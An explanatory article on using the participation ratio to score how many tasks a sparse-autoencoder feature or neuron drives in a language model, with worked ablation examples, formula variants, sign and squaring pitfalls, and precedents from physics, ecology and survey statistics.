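# The participation ratio as a measure of how many tasks a feature drives

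## Features, tasks and causal importance

The participation ratio measures how evenly a total is spread over a list of entries. In a neural network, it can describe how broadly one internal feature matters. A researcher switches the feature off, records how much performance drops on each of several tasks, and uses those drops to calculate the effective number of tasks that the feature drives. With ten tasks, the ratio ranges from 1, when performance drops on only one task, to 10, when it drops equally on all ten. The ratio is an established way to count how many dimensions carry most of the variance in a set of measurements. Applying it to a feature's effects across tasks is not standard, and its meaning there depends on how the researcher produced the list of effects.

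### Units and features

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. To find out how the model does something, researchers pick out parts, called units, that they can score one at a time. A unit may be a neuron (a single number in a layer's list), an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) or a single weight.

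Neurons are convenient units but hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions in the space of activations. They usually find them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition of an activation x as

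x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature, a fixed direction of length one. The coefficient fᵢ(x) is how strongly the feature fires on input x. It is never negative, and it is zero for most features on most inputs. The term b is the same for every input, and the error ε(x) is the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't capture. For the small model Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions.

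Whether features are better units than neurons depends on the purpose. Raters hired by Marks and colleagues found SAE features significantly more interpretable than neurons. But in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found SAE features no better than neurons for locating the variables that a model computes with. The participation ratio is calculated the same way for both, since it needs only a unit that someone can switch off.

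### Why ask whether a feature serves many tasks

One motive for asking how many tasks a feature drives comes from neuroscience. The human brain has partly separate networks for language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models divide the work in a similar way. For each of 46 tasks, they found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most. Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

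A second motive is to explain why training on one task improves another. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained copies of the same base models on the same mathematics problems, some by reinforcement learning, which rewards only a correct final answer, and others by supervised fine-tuning, which has the model imitate worked solutions. Reinforcement learning raised the score of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the CommonsenseQA benchmark from 20.1 to 50.5, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it slightly, to 19.6.

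To find features behind the transfer, the researchers used a sparse crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that describes the activations of several models with one shared dictionary. They took five benchmarks outside mathematics and selected the questions that the reinforcement-learning model answered correctly and the base model got wrong. They then kept only the features that fired more strongly in the reinforcement-learning model on these questions in all five benchmarks. This left fifty features for Qwen3-4B-Base and sixteen for a second base model, Qwen2.5-7B.

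Setting all fifty features to zero made the reinforcement-learning version of Qwen3-4B fail on 46.2% of the selected OpenBookQA questions and 14.0% of the selected SciQ questions, with the other three benchmarks in between. The model also did worse on LogiQA and PIQA, which were not used in the selection. Forcing the features to a high value in the base models corrected between 12.5% and 55.6% of wrong answers on the five original benchmarks.

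Shi and colleagues conclude that the features are task-agnostic and control generalisation. The evidence for the set as a whole is suggestive, but they selected only questions that the first model always answers correctly and the base model never does, so any disturbance can only lower the first model's score and raise the base model's. On multiple-choice questions, reshuffling the answers at random would be enough to correct a fair share of the base model's wrong answers. Ablating and amplifying randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone, but they report no such control.

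The evidence that individual features are general is weaker. The features were selected by how strongly they activate, and they were all removed together. If the fifty features consisted of five groups of ten, each essential to one benchmark and irrelevant to the other four, removing all fifty would still lower performance on all five benchmarks. Showing that an individual feature is general requires removing it alone and measuring the effect on each task separately.

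### Active features and features that matter

A feature can fire throughout a task without the model's answer depending on it. Later layers may not use its direction, or other features may carry the same information. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that separates firing from causal importance in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The tasks included Word Content, where the prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words and the model must give the right label for a new list.

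With one type of SAE, nine features fired on at least 90% of the Word Content examples. Removing these nine cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with a similar firing frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average across 20 different sets. Features that were about equally active therefore had very different effects on accuracy. Near-constant activity on a task also doesn't guarantee importance. With another type of SAE, removing the five features that were almost always active on a copying task lowered accuracy only to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the matched controls.

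Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a similar gap in individual features. They gave each feature an input score, which is high when the tokens that activate the feature match the tokens its direction points to in the vocabulary. They also gave it an output score, which is high when amplifying the feature makes those vocabulary tokens more likely. The two scores were rarely high together. One early feature fired on the word "primary", but amplifying it moderately had no visible effect on the generated text. A late feature had an input score of zero, but amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair. A low output score doesn't prove that a feature is unnecessary for a task, because a feature in the middle of the network may affect later computations without promoting any particular word.

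### One ablation, step by step

The direct way to test whether a task depends on a unit is ablation, which means removing the unit's contribution, or replacing it with a neutral value, and seeing what changes. For example, one could ablate a feature that might carry the information that the subject is plural, and see whether the model still chooses the right verb after "The keys on the table".

1. Run the model on the sentence and record a task metric, here the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is". Suppose it comes to 3.0.
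2. Run the model again up to the layer where the SAE sits, and encode the activation into feature strengths.
3. Set the strength of the chosen feature to zero, rebuild the activation from the remaining features, and add back the SAE's error. The result equals the original activation minus fᵢ(x)vᵢ.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the metric again. Suppose it is now 2.2.
5. Take the difference, 3.0 − 2.2 = 0.8, and average such differences over many sentences of the same kind.

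The average is the feature's causal importance for task t, written I_t. Step 3 adds back the error because an SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. Without it, the difference would combine the effect of removing the feature with the damage from replacing the whole activation with an imperfect copy. Hoang and colleagues add the error back when they measure accuracy. When they study how a feature's effects vary between contexts, they compare two reconstructions that differ only in that feature, which is an equivalent safeguard.

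Setting the unit to zero, as above, is called zero ablation. It suits SAE features fairly well, since zero is their usual value. It is riskier for neurons. Han and colleagues point out that zero can lie outside a neuron's normal range, so performance can drop for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function. Mean ablation replaces the unit's value with its average over a dataset, which removes what is specific to the current input. Resample ablation uses the unit's value on another input, for instance "The key on the table". This keeps every value realistic but measures only what differs between the two inputs, so a feature that fires equally on both scores zero, no matter how much the model's output depends on it.

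All these methods require a separate run for every unit, so an SAE with about 65,000 features, the size that Hoang and colleagues studied, needs about 65,000 runs per input. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all units in the model with only two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change that an ablation would make to a unit's value by the gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to small changes in that value. The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly with the unit's value. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for SAE features except in the earliest layers, where it underestimated the effects.

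### The importance table

Repeating the measurement for many features and tasks gives a table with one row per feature and one column per task. The invented example below uses four tasks and shows each importance as the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the feature is absent.

| Feature | Addition | Verb agreement | Translation | Code output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
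| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The columns form the task set, and each row is one feature's importance profile. Every row here adds up to 12 points, so the four features have the same total importance and differ only in how that importance is spread across the tasks.

Real tables differ in what their rows represent. Han and colleagues selected the most important neurons for each of their 46 tasks, ablated each set as a whole, and measured accuracy on each of the other 45 tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5% when they did not. Each row here represents a group of neurons, so losses on several tasks might again come from several specialised neurons within the group.

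A table with single units as rows exists for a much smaller network. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a plain network with three hidden layers of 300 units on five arithmetic rules at once. The network receives two numbers, a and b, each written as seven binary digits, and must output the last seven binary digits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with a separate block of outputs for each rule. The training also penalised large weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. The researchers repeated the training 30 times from different random starting points.

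The units are the network's 194,700 individual weights. The researchers set each weight to zero in turn, leaving the others unchanged, and computed the average squared change in each rule's block of outputs. This gave each weight a profile of five scores, one per rule. The scores measure how far the outputs move, whether or not any answer becomes wrong, so they are a looser indicator of importance than lost accuracy. The researchers therefore also tested function. For each rule in turn, they kept only the top quarter of weights in each layer and set the rest to zero. The reduced network kept much of its accuracy on the chosen rule and did worse on the others, which supports reading the profiles as a guide to what the weights do.

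Weights in the early layers tended to matter for several rules, and weights in the deeper layers for fewer. Shi, Ouyang and Qian measured this by converting each profile into shares of its total, summing the squared shares, and rescaling the result to run from 0 (all rules equally) to 1 (one rule only). The sum of squared shares is the reciprocal of the participation ratio, so this is a close precedent for using the ratio on causal effects, though for single weights and only as an average over a layer. In the deepest of the three hidden-layer blocks, the median score at the end of training was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a strong one.

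Two design choices raise such numbers. First, before computing the shares, the team set a weight's score for a rule to zero unless the weight ranked in the top quarter for that rule, so a profile with one large score and four middling ones can look like that of a pure specialist. Second, the network handles the rules separately in its output blocks, and the deepest weights are closest to those blocks. A language model has no such blocks, and its tasks all share one output vocabulary.

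In the invented table, feature A clearly drives one task and feature B four, but feature C is harder to classify. Counting the tasks with any effect gives four for C and two for D, although three quarters of C's effect falls on addition. One remedy is a cut-off. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, uses one, marking the top 1% of neurons for each of four tasks and sorting them by whether they are critical to one task, two, three or all four. But a cut-off discards the sizes of the effects, and the count can depend on where it is set. If an effect has to exceed 2 points to count, C drives one task; if 0.5 points is enough, it drives four. A measure of breadth that uses the sizes of the effects would place C somewhere between one task and four.

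## The formula and its reading as an effective number of tasks

The participation ratio places feature C between one task and four without any cut-off. For a feature with causal importances I₁, I₂, …, I_T on T tasks, none of them negative, it is

PR = (ΣI_t)² / ΣI_t²

where Σ means adding up over all T tasks. Feature C has effects of 9, 1, 1 and 1 points. They add up to 12, and 12² is 144. Their squares add up to 81 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 84, so the ratio is 144/84, or about 1.71. Feature A, which matters only for addition, scores exactly 1. Feature D, with two equal effects, scores 2, and feature B, with four, scores 4.

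The ratio separates these features because squaring magnifies large effects more than small ones. All four features have a total importance of 12 points, so the numerator is always 144. The denominator is also 144 when all 12 points are on one task, but only 36 when they are split equally among four tasks.

The formula assumes that no importance is negative. Removing a feature sometimes improves performance on a task, which would make its importance negative, so the researcher must decide how to treat such results before calculating the score. The ratio is also undefined when every effect is zero, because it becomes 0/0. Code that adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero can hide this case. It returns 0, which is below the score of a perfect specialist, if the constant is added to the denominator, and T, the score of a perfect generalist, if the constant is added to every importance.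 A feature with no effects has no breadth to measure, so its score is best left blank.

### Two equivalent forms

Dividing the numerator and the denominator by (ΣI_t)² gives a version in terms of shares. The share p_t = I_t / ΣI is the fraction of the feature's total importance that falls on task t, and

PR = 1 / Σp_t²

Only the shares appear here, so multiplying every effect by the same factor leaves the score unchanged.

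A second version uses the mean and the standard deviation of the importances. Let m be the mean, ΣI_t / T, and let s² be the variance, which equals ΣI_t² / T − m². Then ΣI_t² = T(m² + s²) and (ΣI_t)² = T²m². Substituting both into the definition gives

PR = T²m² / [T(m² + s²)] = T / (1 + s²/m²) = T / (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The score starts from the number of tasks and shrinks as the effects become more uneven. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the score is half the number of tasks.

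For feature C, the mean is 3 and the variance is 84/4 − 9 = 12. CV² is therefore 12/9, and 4 / (1 + 12/9) gives 1.71 again. The variance in this formula divides by T, but some statistics packages divide by T − 1 by default, which would make the variance 16 and the score 1.44. The difference is negligible with hundreds of tasks.

### Bounds, equal effects and copied tasks

In the last formula, CV² is never negative, so PR is at most T, and it equals T only when all the importances are equal.

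For the lower bound, expand the square in the numerator:

(ΣI_t)² = ΣI_t² + 2 × (the sum of I_s × I_t over all pairs of different tasks)

If the importances are non-negative, so are these products. The numerator is then at least as large as the denominator, so PR is at least 1. PR equals 1 only when every product is zero, which happens when only one task has a non-zero effect.

Suppose a feature has k equal effects of size c and no effect on the other tasks. Its effects add up to kc, their squares add up to kc², and the score is (kc)² / (kc²) = k. This justifies calling the ratio an effective number of tasks, since a score of 3 is what a feature would get if it affected three tasks equally and no others. Unequal effects usually give a score that isn't a whole number, such as feature C's 1.71.

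The ratio also behaves like a count when the task set grows. If a researcher adds an exact copy of every task, the sum of the importances and the sum of their squares both double, so the score becomes (2ΣI_t)² / (2ΣI_t²), which is twice its former value. Many measures of spread lack this property. Entropy, for example, rises by a fixed amount instead. A score therefore has no meaning without its task set, since copying the tasks doubles the score without changing the feature's function.

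### Two random draws

The sum in the formula 1/Σp_t² is the chance of drawing the same task twice from a box of tickets. Each ticket has the name of a task on it, and the number of tickets for each task is proportional to the feature's importance for that task. For feature C, nine of the twelve tickets would read "addition", and the other three tasks would have one ticket each. If someone draws a ticket, puts it back and draws again, the chance that both tickets are for task t is p_t × p_t. Adding these chances over all tasks gives Σp_t², the chance that both tickets are for the same task.

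With k equally important tasks, the chance of a match is 1/k. The participation ratio is the number of equally important tasks that would give the same chance of a match as the feature. For feature C, that chance is 84/144, or 58%. Two equally important tasks would give 50% and one would give 100%, so the effective number of tasks is between one and two.

Something close to this draw happens in physics. Kramer and MacKinnon (1993), in *Localization*, review how electrons behave in disordered materials, where irregularities can trap an electron in a small region. They relate the physical counterpart of Σp_t² to the probability that a particle will be back at its starting site after an infinitely long time. This probability is high when the electron occupies few sites and falls almost to zero when it spreads over the whole material.

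The random draw of tickets is a way to interpret the participation ratio, and it doesn't predict anything about the network's behaviour. A feature's importances are a list of effects measured by ablation, and nobody draws from that list at random.

### Four profiles on ten tasks

The invented profiles below cover ten tasks, so they can differ in more ways. Their letters do not refer to the features in the earlier table.

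| Profile | Importances | ΣI | ΣI² | PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, then nine 0s | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, then seven 0s | 12 | 48 | 3 |
| C | 10, then nine 1s | 19 | 109 | 3.31 |
| D | ten 1s | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Profiles A and D score at the two bounds and are easy to interpret. Profile B's score can also be read literally, since the feature affects three tasks equally. Profile C has almost the same score as B, but one task accounts for 53% of the total importance and the other nine for about 5% each, so no group of three tasks stands out.

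In profile C, two ticket draws both land on the large task with probability 100/361, or 27.7%, and on the same small task with probability 9/361, or 2.5%. The draws therefore match with probability 30.2%, and the reciprocal, 3.31, is C's score. Nearly all the matches involve the large task, but the nine small effects still raise the score from 1, its value in profile A, because they reduce the large task's share from 100% to 53%. If each small effect were about 0.88 instead of 1, C would score 3, the same as B.

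A researcher would want to distinguish between the features in these two profiles. Removing the feature in profile B would harm three tasks and leave seven untouched, while removing the feature in profile C would harm one task badly and the other nine slightly. Depending on how large a point is in practice, the feature in profile C might be called a specialist with side effects or a general feature on which one task relies heavily. The score of 3.31 is no reason to prefer either description.

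Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) met the same ambiguity in real data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They asked 15 language models for 50 metaphors about time each, and had another model label what each response compared time to. Among the 617 responses that settled on a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. Two equally popular metaphors would give a similar value, but 85.1% of these responses compared time to a river, and the rest were scattered over many minor alternatives. The researchers used the exponential of the entropy, another kind of effective number with the same problem, so they also reported the largest share.

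The largest share, p_max, helps interpret the participation ratio, which must lie between 1/p_max and 1/p_max². The lower limit holds because every share is at most p_max, so Σp_t² is at most p_max × Σp_t, which is p_max. The upper limit holds because Σp_t² includes p_max² as one of its terms. In profile B the largest share is 33% and the score of 3 is at its lower limit, so all the affected tasks have equal shares. In profile C the largest share is 53%, so the score could lie anywhere from 1.9 to 3.61. The actual score of 3.31 is near the top of that range, which indicates one large effect and many small ones.

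The score also doesn't show which tasks a feature drives, because rearranging the importances changes neither sum. Profile B's three equal effects could fall on any of the 120 possible sets of three tasks out of ten, and the score would still be 3. One feature with this score might serve three kinds of arithmetic, and another might serve addition, translation and code. A researcher who wants to know whether a feature's tasks have anything in common has to look at the profile itself.

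### From vibrating glass to market shares

The name comes from physics. Clark and Del Maestro (2015), in *Moments of the inverse participation ratio for the Laplacian*, credit the ratio to Bell and Dean (1970), in *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica*. Bell and Dean calculated how atoms move in models of silica glass. In a perfect crystal, vibrations run through the whole material. The vibrations in the glass were generally less extended, and the most confined ones tended to occur at high frequencies and near the edges of the frequency bands. The participation ratio summarizes each vibration as the fraction of atoms that take part in it.

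For a vibration that displaces atom i by x_i, the physical participation ratio is (Σx_i²)² / (nΣx_i⁴), where n is the number of atoms. The squared displacement x_i², which is proportional to the atom's energy of motion, replaces the causal importance I_t. Dividing by n turns the effective number of atoms into a fraction, which runs from 1/n when a single atom moves to 1 when all atoms move equally. *Structural, mechanical, and vibrational properties of particulate physical gels* (2021) gives both the fraction and the number of particles that participate.

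The entries can be quantities other than squared displacements. *Phonon density of states of silica (SiO2) nanopore via molecular dynamics simulations* (2025) uses simulated motion to calculate each atom's contribution to the vibrations at a given energy, divides each contribution by the total, and applies the share formula to the results. A feature's shares of importance over tasks can be calculated the same way, using its importance for each task in place of each atom's contribution.

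Clark and Del Maestro provide a benchmark for values below the maximum. They studied vibration-like patterns on random networks of 200 to 10,000 sites. Most of these patterns reached essentially all the sites, but with strengths that varied as if at random. The average of the inverse ratio approached 3 however densely the sites were connected, so the effective number of sites was about a third of the total. The CV formula explains this value because the displacements behave like random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. The squares of such draws have a CV² of 2, which gives n / (1 + 2). A score of one third of the maximum can therefore arise when all the entries take part unevenly, so it doesn't necessarily mean that two thirds of them are irrelevant.

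Other fields use the same formula under different names. Ecologists calculate the inverse Simpson index from the number of individuals in each species and read it as an effective number of species. Economists sum the squared market shares of an industry's firms to get the Herfindahl index, and its reciprocal is the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same index. In political science, Laakso and Taagepera's effective number of parties applies the formula to shares of votes or seats. A parliament divided 45%, 45% and 10% has 2.4 effective parties, which fits the impression of two major parties and a minor third.

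Survey statisticians use the formula to measure how much information a sample contains when some respondents count more than others. If respondent i has weight w_i, Kish's effective sample size is (Σw_i)² / Σw_i². If the answers are independent and each has variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ² × Σw_i² / (Σw_i)², which is σ² divided by the effective sample size. A survey of 1,000 people whose weights have a coefficient of variation of 1 is therefore as precise as an equally weighted survey of 500.

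Kish's number is "effective" in a stronger sense than the number of tasks is, because it predicts the precision of an average, which a statistician can check. No comparable result connects a feature's participation ratio to the network's behaviour. Two features that both score 3 have the same chance of a match in the ticket draw, but the mathematics doesn't imply that they play similar roles in the computation or respond similarly to further training.

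### Inverse ratios and fractions

Physicists often report the inverse participation ratio (IPR), but they define it in more than one way, so a reader comparing scores from different papers needs to check which version each one uses. The nanopore study uses Σp², which falls from 1 to 1/N as more of the N atoms take part. Clark and Del Maestro multiply this by the number of sites, n, so it falls from n to 1. Kramer and MacKinnon's review uses the name "inverse participation number" both for a quantity that grows with the volume an electron occupies and for the return probability, which shrinks with it.

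Applied to the ten-task profiles, the main versions give the following values.

| Version | Formula | Profile A | Profile C | Profile D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio as a number | 1/Σp² | 1 | 3.31 | 10 |
| Participation ratio as a fraction | 1/(TΣp²) | 0.1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Inverse ratio | Σp² | 1 | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| Inverse ratio times T | TΣp² | 10 | 3.02 | 1 |

The first and last versions are the easiest to confuse because both range from 1 to T, but one rises as the other falls. A mix-up would go unnoticed for profile C, where they give 3.31 and 3.02, but it would make the perfect specialist A look like a perfect generalist.

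### The ratio over covariance eigenvalues

In neuroscience and machine learning, "participation ratio" usually refers to a measure of dimension. A researcher records the activity of many neurons or units over many inputs and asks how many independent directions the activity varies in. The starting point is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of units varies together. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in the space of activity, ordered by how much the activity varies along each. As Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, explain, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are the amounts of variance along these directions. Writing λᵢ for the eigenvalues, the dimension is

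PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If three directions have equal variance and the others have none, the participation ratio is 3. Wu and Pillow note that a few components often capture much of the variability in large neural recordings, and the ratio is then far smaller than the number of neurons.

The eigenvalue ratio uses the same formula but describes a whole population of units, not a single feature. It measures how activity varies, so it needs no ablation and gives no evidence about what the activity causes. Its entries correspond to directions computed from the data rather than to tasks a researcher chooses.

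The ratio over eigenvalues and the ratio over tasks also treat copies differently. If a recording includes every neuron twice, each original eigenvalue doubles and the added ones are zero, because a copy adds no new direction of variation. The eigenvalue ratio therefore stays the same, so it discounts neurons that carry the same signal. Copying every task doubles the ratio over tasks, because that ratio counts two copies of one task as two tasks.

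Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphors also show that the eigenvalue version ignores how large the differences between responses are. The researchers converted each response into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared twelve topics. Time was the least varied topic by the average similarity of each model's own responses, but one of the two most varied by the participation ratio and a related measure called effective rank. The responses were close together, but the ratio was high because the small differences between them pointed in many directions.

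### The closest uses inside neural networks

Two 2026 studies apply the ratio to individual units or to causal effects, but neither applies it to a feature's effects on different tasks.

Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, calculate a separate participation ratio for each hidden unit in small networks that add numbers modulo a prime p, which is like adding hours on a clock with p hours. The networks represent numbers as waves around the clock, with up to (p − 1)/2 different frequencies, and the incoming weights of a hidden unit can contain several of these waves at once. Kam and colleagues measure the power of each frequency in a unit's weights, and the participation ratio of these powers gives the effective number of frequencies the unit carries.

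They trained networks with eight values of p, fourteen widths and seven strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. For each setting they averaged the ratio over the hidden units, giving more influence to units with more power. In the 251 settings that reached over 99% accuracy on unseen sums, the average ranged from 1.04 to 1.76, with a median of 1.139. Units in successful networks therefore specialised almost completely in one frequency. The highest average across all settings was 6.61. Every setting with an average above 3 had weak or no weight decay, and none exceeded 90.3% accuracy. At the weaker strengths of weight decay, higher accuracy went with a lower ratio.

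This is a good precedent for treating the ratio as a score of how specialised a unit is. The score also has some meaning beyond the formula, because it is low in networks that have found a general solution and high in networks that have memorised many of their examples. But the entries are powers of waves in the weights, and a unit can have a strong wave in its incoming weights without the output depending on it, just as a feature can fire without affecting the answer. Even when the average is close to 1, a few units may carry several frequencies.

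A group of narrow specialists can score as highly as a group of generalists, and adding more specialists raises the group's score. In the same study, Kam and colleagues also added up the power at each frequency over all hidden units and calculated one ratio for the whole network. For p = 47 and the widest networks, the ratio was 22.4 out of 23 possible frequencies, even though each unit carried little more than one. If each of h units carries one of K frequencies, chosen at random, the network's ratio should be about hK / (h + K − 1). This formula has no adjustable parameters and accounts for 91% of the variation in the measured values.

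Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, come closer to measuring causal importance by estimating how many directions in a layer of a language model influence its output. They define this number, the causal dimensionality, through the rates at which the model's outputs respond to small changes in the activation. Computing it exactly for Gemma-2-2B would take about 2,300 backward passes per input, so they instead used attribution patching to score each SAE feature on 200 passages of general text and counted the features above a fixed threshold. They repeated the count with dictionaries of 16,384 to 1,048,576 features and fitted a curve that levels off as the dictionary grows. Its limit is about 1,990, close to the 2,304 dimensions of the activation.

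They also applied the participation ratio to the list of feature scores, which requires no threshold. The result was about 280 for every dictionary size. In the abstract they present 280 as a lower bound on the causal dimensionality, but in the main text they call the bound heuristic and explicitly do not claim it as a theorem. The ratio provably never exceeds the exponential of the entropy of the same list of scores. But the causal dimensionality is the exponential of the entropy of a different list, the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the response rates, and no proof connects the two lists. The fitted value is also very uncertain. It is based on four dictionary sizes, and resampling them gave a 95% interval from 545 to 5,130.

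The sevenfold gap between 280 and 1,990 is unsurprising even if both numbers are accurate, because squaring gives the most influential features most of the weight. Thousands of features with small scores therefore add little to the ratio, just as the nine small effects in profile C add little.

In a table of features and tasks, each column lists the effects of all features on one task, and each row lists the effects of one feature on all tasks. Applying Sarkar and Deka's ratio to a column gives the effective number of features behind that task, which they calculate for general text. Applying it to a row gives the effective number of tasks that the feature drives. The two numbers can be very different. If 280 features each served a separate topic, and the topics appeared equally often in the text, the column for general text would score 280 and every row would score 1.

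### How established the use over tasks is

The index that Shi, Ouyang and Qian applied to single weights in their arithmetic network is still the closest match to a row-wise participation ratio on causal effects. If their rescaling is linear, their medians for the deepest weights convert to roughly 2.4 effective rules out of five with no penalty on large weights, and 1.1 with a strong penalty. The conversion is approximate because they averaged the index over a layer before taking the median, and taking the reciprocal of that average gives a different result from averaging the reciprocals.

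The participation ratio of per-task effects appears to have no established use for features in language models. Studies that test causal effects on several tasks usually remove units in groups, as Han and colleagues did with each task's critical neurons, so they don't measure how each unit affects each task. Hoang and colleagues found that some SAE features recur across tasks, which makes those features natural candidates for a breadth score. But the researchers treat recurrence only as an association, and they also tested each task's features as a set.

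The formula has been used for decades in several fields, but applying it to a feature's importance profile is a proposal. There is no agreed task set, no standard measure of importance to put into the formula, and no published scale for judging whether a score of 3 out of 10 is high or low for a language-model feature.

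## How signs, squares and units change the score

The formula takes a list of non-negative numbers, but an ablation experiment doesn't directly produce one. Researchers must first decide how to handle negative effects, whether to square the effects, how to measure performance, how to make tasks comparable and how to intervene on the feature. Any of these decisions can change whether a feature looks like a specialist or a generalist.

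### Features that hurt performance

Removing a feature sometimes improves the model's answers. When Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ablated one feature in Gemma-2-9B in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, the probability that the model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" rose from 34.9% to 40.3%. Removing larger units can also help. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes attention heads that consistently lower performance on a task.

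Suppose that ablating a feature lowers performance by 6 points on each of two tasks, changes nothing on two others, and raises performance by 4 points on each of the last two. Counting drops as positive, the raw effects are 6, 6, 0, 0, −4 and −4. They add up to 4 and their squares add up to 104, so the formula gives 16/104, or 0.15, for a feature that affects four tasks. If the gains were 6 points each, the sum and the score would both be zero. The score can fall below its usual lower bound of 1 because squaring the sum multiplies effects together, and the product of a positive and a negative effect is negative.

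A score below 1 shows that the effects' signs were left in by mistake, but the same mistake can also give a score that looks valid. Effects of 6, 6, 6 and −2 give 2.29, while their absolute values give 3.57.

There are three common-sense repairs, with different results for the six-task example.

| Treatment | Numbers in the formula | PR |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 6, 6, 0, 0, 4, 4 | 3.85 |
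| Losses only | 6, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Losses and gains separately | 6, 6 and 4, 4 | 2 and 2 |

Taking absolute values counts the tasks that a feature influences in either direction, so a feature that supports two tasks and hinders two others looks like one that supports all four. Keeping only losses counts just the tasks that the feature supports, but then a feature that supports one task and hinders nine gets the same score as one that supports one task and doesn't affect the others.

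Separate scores avoid both problems. They also allow a reader to recover the absolute-value score, given the total loss L and the total gain G:

PR of absolute values = (L + G)² / (L² / PR of losses + G² / PR of gains)

In the example, this is 20² / (144/2 + 64/2) = 3.85. When a feature has substantial effects in both directions, the safest default is therefore to report a score and a total for each direction.

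Researchers who use absolute values must also decide whether to take them before or after averaging over prompts. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) takes the absolute value for each pair of prompts and then averages. If a feature helps on half of a task's prompts and hurts equally on the other half, this method gives it a large importance, while averaging first gives it zero. Taking absolute values first is right if importance means influence on individual answers, and averaging first is right if it means contribution to overall performance.

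It is hard to say how often a feature's sign differs between tasks, but Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide a hint in *PULSE*. They studied prompts that contain a few solved examples before the question. For each of 64 questions per dataset, they sampled 32 sets of examples and measured how much each set strengthened the model's preference for the right answer. They then scored every SAE feature by whether it fired more strongly with the more useful sets. For Gemma-2-2B, they kept the 512 features with the highest scores and the 512 with the most negative in each of four text-classification datasets.

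Most of the selected features appeared in only one dataset. Of the 497 that appeared in exactly two, 219 (44.1%) had a positive score in one and a negative score in the other. Signs were mixed for 39 of the 64 features that appeared in three datasets (60.9%) and for 3 of the 4 that appeared in all four (75.0%).

Every additional dataset is another opportunity for disagreement, so the rising percentages don't show that broader features are less consistent. If coin tosses decided the signs, the percentages would be 50, 75 and 87.5, so the real signs agreed somewhat more often than they would by chance. The signs describe associations between a feature's activity and the usefulness of the examples, which Hao and colleagues warn against reading as causal effects. The signs of ablation effects could be more or less consistent. Still, a researcher can't assume that a feature has the same sign on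 every task.

### Squaring the effects first

In the physics version of the ratio, the entries are squared amplitudes, such as the squared displacements of atoms. Substituting a feature's importances for the amplitudes therefore squares them once too often. Profile C, with one effect of 10 and nine of 1, then scores 109² / 10,009 = 1.19 instead of 3.31. The large task's share rises from 53% to 92%, so a feature with an ambiguous profile is scored as a near-perfect specialist.

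The extra squaring doesn't change the score when the effects are equal. Three equal effects still give 3, so testing code on such profiles won't show which convention it uses. When the effects are unequal, the squared version is always lower (by Hölder's inequality), and the gap can be noticeable even if they vary gently. *Localization in tight-binding models with power-law distributed couplings* (2026) gives a ratio of 2N/3 in the physics convention for a long sine wave along a line of N sites. Applying the formula to the wave's unsquared heights gives about 0.81N.

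Physicists often leave out the numerator, which can also cause errors. *Classical versus quantum Anderson localization in disordered systems* (2026) defines the ratio as one divided by the sum of the fourth powers, which is correct for amplitudes whose squares add up to 1. A feature's shares add up to 1 without being squared, so using them in this formula gives an effective number of 1,000 for ten equally important tasks, instead of 10.

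Physicists square amplitudes because the squares represent probabilities or energies, which add up to a meaningful total. A researcher who wants to divide a loss of accuracy among tasks has no similar reason to square it. But the measure of importance may already contain a square. Shi, Ouyang and Qian scored individual weights by the average squared change in the output, so their index already follows the squared convention.

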